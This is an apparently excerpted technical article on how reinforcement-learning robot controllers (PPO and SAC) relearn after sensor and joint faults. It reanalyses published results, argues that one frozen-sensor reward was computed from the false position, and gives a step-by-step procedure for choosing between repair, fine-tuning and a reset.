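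The first version of the paper, from July 2024, measured early learning speed over 30,000 steps. The benchmark was the performance an agent learning from scratch reached in those steps. The table shows how many fewer steps each alternative needed to match it.

| Algorithm | Kept | Frozen sensor | Slipping elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Parameters, with or without experience | Never reached it | 68% fewer |
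| SAC | Parameters and experience | Never reached it | 93% fewer |
| SAC | Parameters only | Never reached it | 96% fewer |
| SAC | Experience only | 20% fewer | 22% fewer |

SAC's old parameters therefore also slowed early learning with the frozen sensor. The differences between SAC's starting points mostly faded with longer training. SAC doesn't start learning until its buffer reaches a minimum size, so the old experience may have helped a fresh SAC network simply by removing that delay.

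### Why old parameters helped with one fault and not the other

With the slipping elbow, the policy still receives the gripper's true position, so it can correct each overshoot, as the one-number loop did with a weak motor. The old parameters already produce the right response to most readings, so training only has to adjust them.

The frozen sensor also makes the calculated gripper position wrong. The gripper appears to be about a metre from the target, and neither the old policy nor its value estimates were trained on such distances. Schoepp and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result to this mismatch between the observation and the arm's real condition.

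Limited exploration may also have contributed. PPO adds random variation to its actions and learns how much to add. In this implementation, the standard deviation starts at 1 and usually shrinks as the policy improves. A policy that keeps its old parameters would then try only small changes to a response that no longer works, while a reset policy would try large ones. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

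### Four more dynamics faults

The same researchers tested relearning on the four-legged robot with the restricted hip, halved leg and dangling leg described earlier, and with a fourth dynamics fault, an ankle with a restricted range. In the first version of the paper, PPO that kept its old parameters earned between 934 and 2,919 at onset across the four faults, and between 3,006 and 4,681 after 300,000 steps. With each fault, the old policy was at least as good at onset as a new one after 300,000 steps.

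SAC gave nearly the opposite result. Keeping its old parameters helped only with the restricted hip. With the other three faults, a SAC learner that kept them failed to match one trained from scratch within 300,000 steps. Emptying the 500,000-step buffer while keeping the parameters worsened performance. Schoepp and colleagues suggest that SAC had come to rely on actions that earned high reward on the healthy robot but did not suit the damaged one. They also suggest that a nearly empty buffer destabilises learning because the updates depend on a few unfamiliar experiences.

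The rule "keep the parameters when the physics changes" therefore holds for PPO in these tests but not for SAC.

### Was the reward computed from the false position?

With the frozen sensor, an untrained policy and a well-trained one both scored −47.7 at onset. This is hard to explain if the reward measured the real arm, because the two policies should score very differently on a healthy machine.

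First, the returns must come from the graded reward, which is the negative of the gripper's distance from the target in metres. The standard version of the task gives −1 whenever the gripper is more than 5 centimetres from the target, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, an untrained policy could score −29.2 only by keeping the gripper within 5 centimetres of the target for about 21 of the 50 steps.

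A return of −47.7 then means an average distance of 95 centimetres. In this task, targets lie within 15 centimetres of the gripper's starting point along each axis, so they are at most 26 centimetres away. To average 95 centimetres, the real gripper would have to move quickly away from the target at the start and stay about a metre from it. The Farama Foundation later corrected the starting positions in these tasks, so the older version may differ slightly. But the policies that relearned with the slipping elbow scored −0.7, which means that the distances over all 50 steps added up to 70 centimetres, so the arm cannot have started far from its targets.

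The final return of −20.0 is just as odd. An arm that never moved would earn about −7 on average, and no worse than −13 for the most distant target. PPO should easily learn to stand still, since that requires no sensor, so after 6 million steps with a true reward it should not have done worse than a motionless arm.

A reward computed from the false position explains all of these numbers. The standard simulator calculates the reward from the entries that repeat the gripper's position, and the fault corrupts those entries. In the simplified two-link arm used earlier, a 1.3-radian error in the shoulder reading puts the calculated gripper position 94 centimetres from the real one. The reported distance is then large whatever the policy does, so a trained and an untrained policy get nearly the same score.

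This is an inference, because neither version of the paper describes how the program computed the reward, and the paper has no link to its code. The researchers describe the fault as affecting the observation but not the dynamics. Another mistake would produce the same returns. If the program wrote −1.5 into the simulated joint to calculate the false position and never restored the true angle, the arm itself would be in the wrong posture. A replay of recorded actions or a log of the true gripper position would distinguish between the two explanations.

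The gap between the untrained policy's two scores, −47.7 and −29.2, is weaker evidence than it looks. The slipping elbow changes the physics, and 0.05 radians of slip at every step could total 2.5 radians over an episode. A false reading can also change where the policy sends the arm, because even an untrained network responds to its inputs. The untrained policy's score on a healthy arm would be a better comparison.

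### What a policy learns from a false reward

If the inference is correct, PPO learned after the fault to bring the calculated gripper position closer to the target, which can move the real gripper away from the target.

Suppose the two-link arm has a true shoulder angle of 0.60 and an elbow angle of 0.5, which puts its gripper exactly on the target. The shoulder sensor is stuck at −1.5, so the calculated position is 1.34 metres from the target and the reward is −1.34. If the policy bends the elbow to 2.61, the calculated position is 0.69 metres from the target, as close as the elbow alone can bring it. The reward rises to −0.69, but the real gripper is now 0.70 metres from the target.

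The reset policy's score of −20.0, against −47.3 for the policy that kept its old parameters, would then show only that the reset policy was better at reducing the false distance. It would give no reason to discard a policy's parameters after a real sensor fault. The slipping-elbow results are unaffected, because every sensor was correct in that test.

### A frozen shoulder sensor on a NAO robot

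An earlier experiment had a different result. In the master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning Algorithmic Adaptation to Machine Hardware Faults*, Schoepp (2021) trained a simulated NAO, a small humanoid robot, to touch random points in front of it with a fingertip. The reward at each step was the negative of the distance between fingertip and target. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if the fingertip came within a millimetre of the target.

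In one test, the shoulder-pitch sensor always reported −2.0 radians. In another, a dynamics fault stopped a different shoulder joint from moving. The table shows the change in average return over 30 runs, compared with the healthy robot. "Partway" is 2 million steps after onset for PPO and 300,000 for SAC, and "end" is about 5.9 million for PPO and 1.5 million for SAC.

| Fault | Algorithm | Kept | Early | Partway | End |
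|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | PPO | Parameters and experience | −20.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| | PPO | Nothing | −204.2 | −28.8 | −12.9 |
| | SAC | Parameters and experience | −49.7 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| | SAC | Parameters only | −32.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| | SAC | Nothing | −120.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Locked joint | PPO | Parameters and experience | −21.3 | −4.3 | −0.4 |
| | PPO | Nothing | −125.5 | −26.0 | −11.9 |
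| | SAC | Parameters and experience | −5.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| | SAC | Parameters only | −3.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| | SAC | Nothing | −128.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Here the old parameters helped PPO with both the frozen sensor and the locked joint. The final gap for the frozen sensor is uncertain because results varied widely between runs trained from scratch. SAC also started better with the old parameters, but with the frozen sensor, training from scratch gave slightly better performance after 300,000 steps. The "early" figures overstate how much of the difference appears at onset, since each averages ten tests spread over up to 100,000 steps of learning.

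The near-complete recovery suggests that this reward came from the true fingertip position. At −2.0 radians the upper arm points more than 90 degrees away from straight ahead, while the targets lie in a small box in front of the robot. A fingertip position calculated from that angle would probably have stayed far from the targets, and the reported return could not then have recovered to its healthy level.

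The policy also received the vector from fingertip to target. Without memory, it could hardly have placed the fingertip so accurately if that vector had been false too. Schoepp does not state which angles the program used to calculate the vector, but it probably used the true ones and corrupted only the shoulder angle's entry. If so, the fault was much milder than a real encoder failure, which fits the thesis's explanation that the networks learned to ignore the useless entry.

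A third test, in which the robot's finger joints stopped responding, was inconclusive because PPO's return was already falling before the fault began. According to the thesis, one possible cause is that the algorithm had not been tuned for the extra joints.

### Would a range check have caught the fault?

The manufacturer's limits for the Fetch arm's shoulder-lift joint are −70 and +87 degrees, or about −1.22 and 1.52 radians. A reading of −1.5 is 0.28 radians below the lower limit, so a range check would catch the fault at the first false reading. The controller could then use one of the run-time responses already described instead of relearning with an impossible reading.

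The NAO's shoulder-pitch joint can move between −2.0857 and 2.0857 radians, so a range check would not catch its false reading of −2.0. A check on the rate of change would usually catch the jump when the fault begins. Neither experiment froze a sensor at its last good value, a fault that both checks would miss.

### Which stored experience remains valid

Records stored before a sensor fault still correctly describe how the machine moves, but their readings are no longer the ones the policy will receive. After a dynamics fault, the reading in each old record is still right, but the next reading may be wrong for the changed machine.

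A program can often convert the old records instead of discarding them. Suppose the buffer for the one-number loop, x′ = 1.1x + u, contains a reading of 0.10, a push of −0.06 and a next reading of 0.05. The table shows the correct record after each fault.

| Fault | Reading | Push | Next reading | What the conversion requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor bias of 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.15 | The size of the bias |
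| Sensor frozen at 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.30 | The frozen value |
| Motor at half strength | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.05 | The remaining strength |
| Growth of 1.3 instead of 1.1 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.07 | The new growth factor |

The stored reward stays correct for the sensor faults because the true state and the push are unchanged. The program has to recalculate it for the weak motor because the larger push carries a larger penalty. For sensor noise, the program adds a random error to each reading and uses the same error when that reading is repeated at the start of the next record.

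The frozen value is easy to find because the sensor reports it. The new growth factor has to be measured on the damaged machine, as do the effects of most dynamics faults. Some old records can still be used without conversion after a dynamics fault. For example, if a hip can now move only 5 degrees either way and the fault changed nothing else, every record in which the hip stayed within that range is still correct.

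When the program converts old records, it has to recalculate every entry that depends on the faulty sensor, including the gripper's position. A frozen sensor also hides a joint's position, so what usually follows a given observation depends on where that joint tends to be, which in the old records depends on the old policy. The converted records become less representative as the new policy moves the arm differently, so the learner should gradually replace them with new ones.

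Neither study tried this conversion; both only kept or discarded the old experience as it was. The thesis gives some evidence that unconverted records do harm. Emptying SAC's buffer improved the early result by about 17 points with the frozen sensor, compared with 2 points with the locked joint. The frozen sensor makes the shoulder entry wrong in nearly every old record, while the locked joint mainly invalidates records in which that joint moved. The buffer held a million steps, so without emptying, 70 percent of it still came from the healthy robot after 300,000 steps of relearning.

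### Choosing between repair, fine-tuning and a reset

The decision depends on what still works after the fault, and the order of the steps matters because an incorrect reward makes every later comparison unreliable.

1. **Save the old parameters.** Include the normalisation statistics and the stored experience. Schoepp points out that a policy that adapts to a fault loses its knowledge of the healthy machine, and that it is unclear whether further training after a repair would restore it. A saved copy makes this unnecessary.
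2. **Undo the fault if possible.** Replacing an encoder lets the old policy work again without any training. So does subtracting a known bias from the readings, or a known slip from the commands.
3. **Find a reward that does not depend on the faulty sensor.** An external camera could measure the gripper's position, for example. If the only available reward comes from the broken sensor, the policy should not relearn on the real machine.
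4. **Relearn in a simulator where possible.** After a pure sensor fault, the original simulator is as accurate as it was before, and only the readings need changing. After a dynamics fault, someone first has to measure the new physics and put it into the simulator.
5. **Test the old policy with learning switched off.** Compare its true return with those of an untrained policy and of one that stands still. If the old policy is clearly better than both, fine-tune it. If it is no better, train a reset policy beside it for a short time and keep whichever does better.
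6. **Convert the stored experience or leave it out.** PPO needs no decision, because it discards its experience after one update. For SAC, keep the records that are still correct, convert the others if the fault is known, and otherwise empty the buffer. If emptying it makes learning unstable, as it did on the four-legged robot, collect some new experience before the first update.
7. **Repair the machine if a policy trained from scratch also fails.** In a simulator with the fault present, such a policy gives a rough estimate of the best return still available. If that return is too low for the job, no choice of parameters will help.

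For fine-tuning with PPO, Schoepp and colleagues reset the learning rate to its initial value when the fault began, because it had fallen during training. Making the actions more random might also help a policy that has stopped exploring, but they did not test this.

The time relearning takes on a real machine is another reason to relearn in simulation or repair the fault. In the first version of the paper, PPO came close to its final return on the Fetch arm within 100,000 steps and SAC within 50,000, which took a reported 11 and 9 minutes in simulation. A real arm that takes 0.04 seconds per step would need about 67 and 33 minutes of continuous motion, plus the time to reset it between episodes. On the four-legged robot, the 3 million steps that took PPO 30 minutes in simulation would be about 42 hours of walking, and for much of that time the robot would be trying out actions with a part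 known to be broken.
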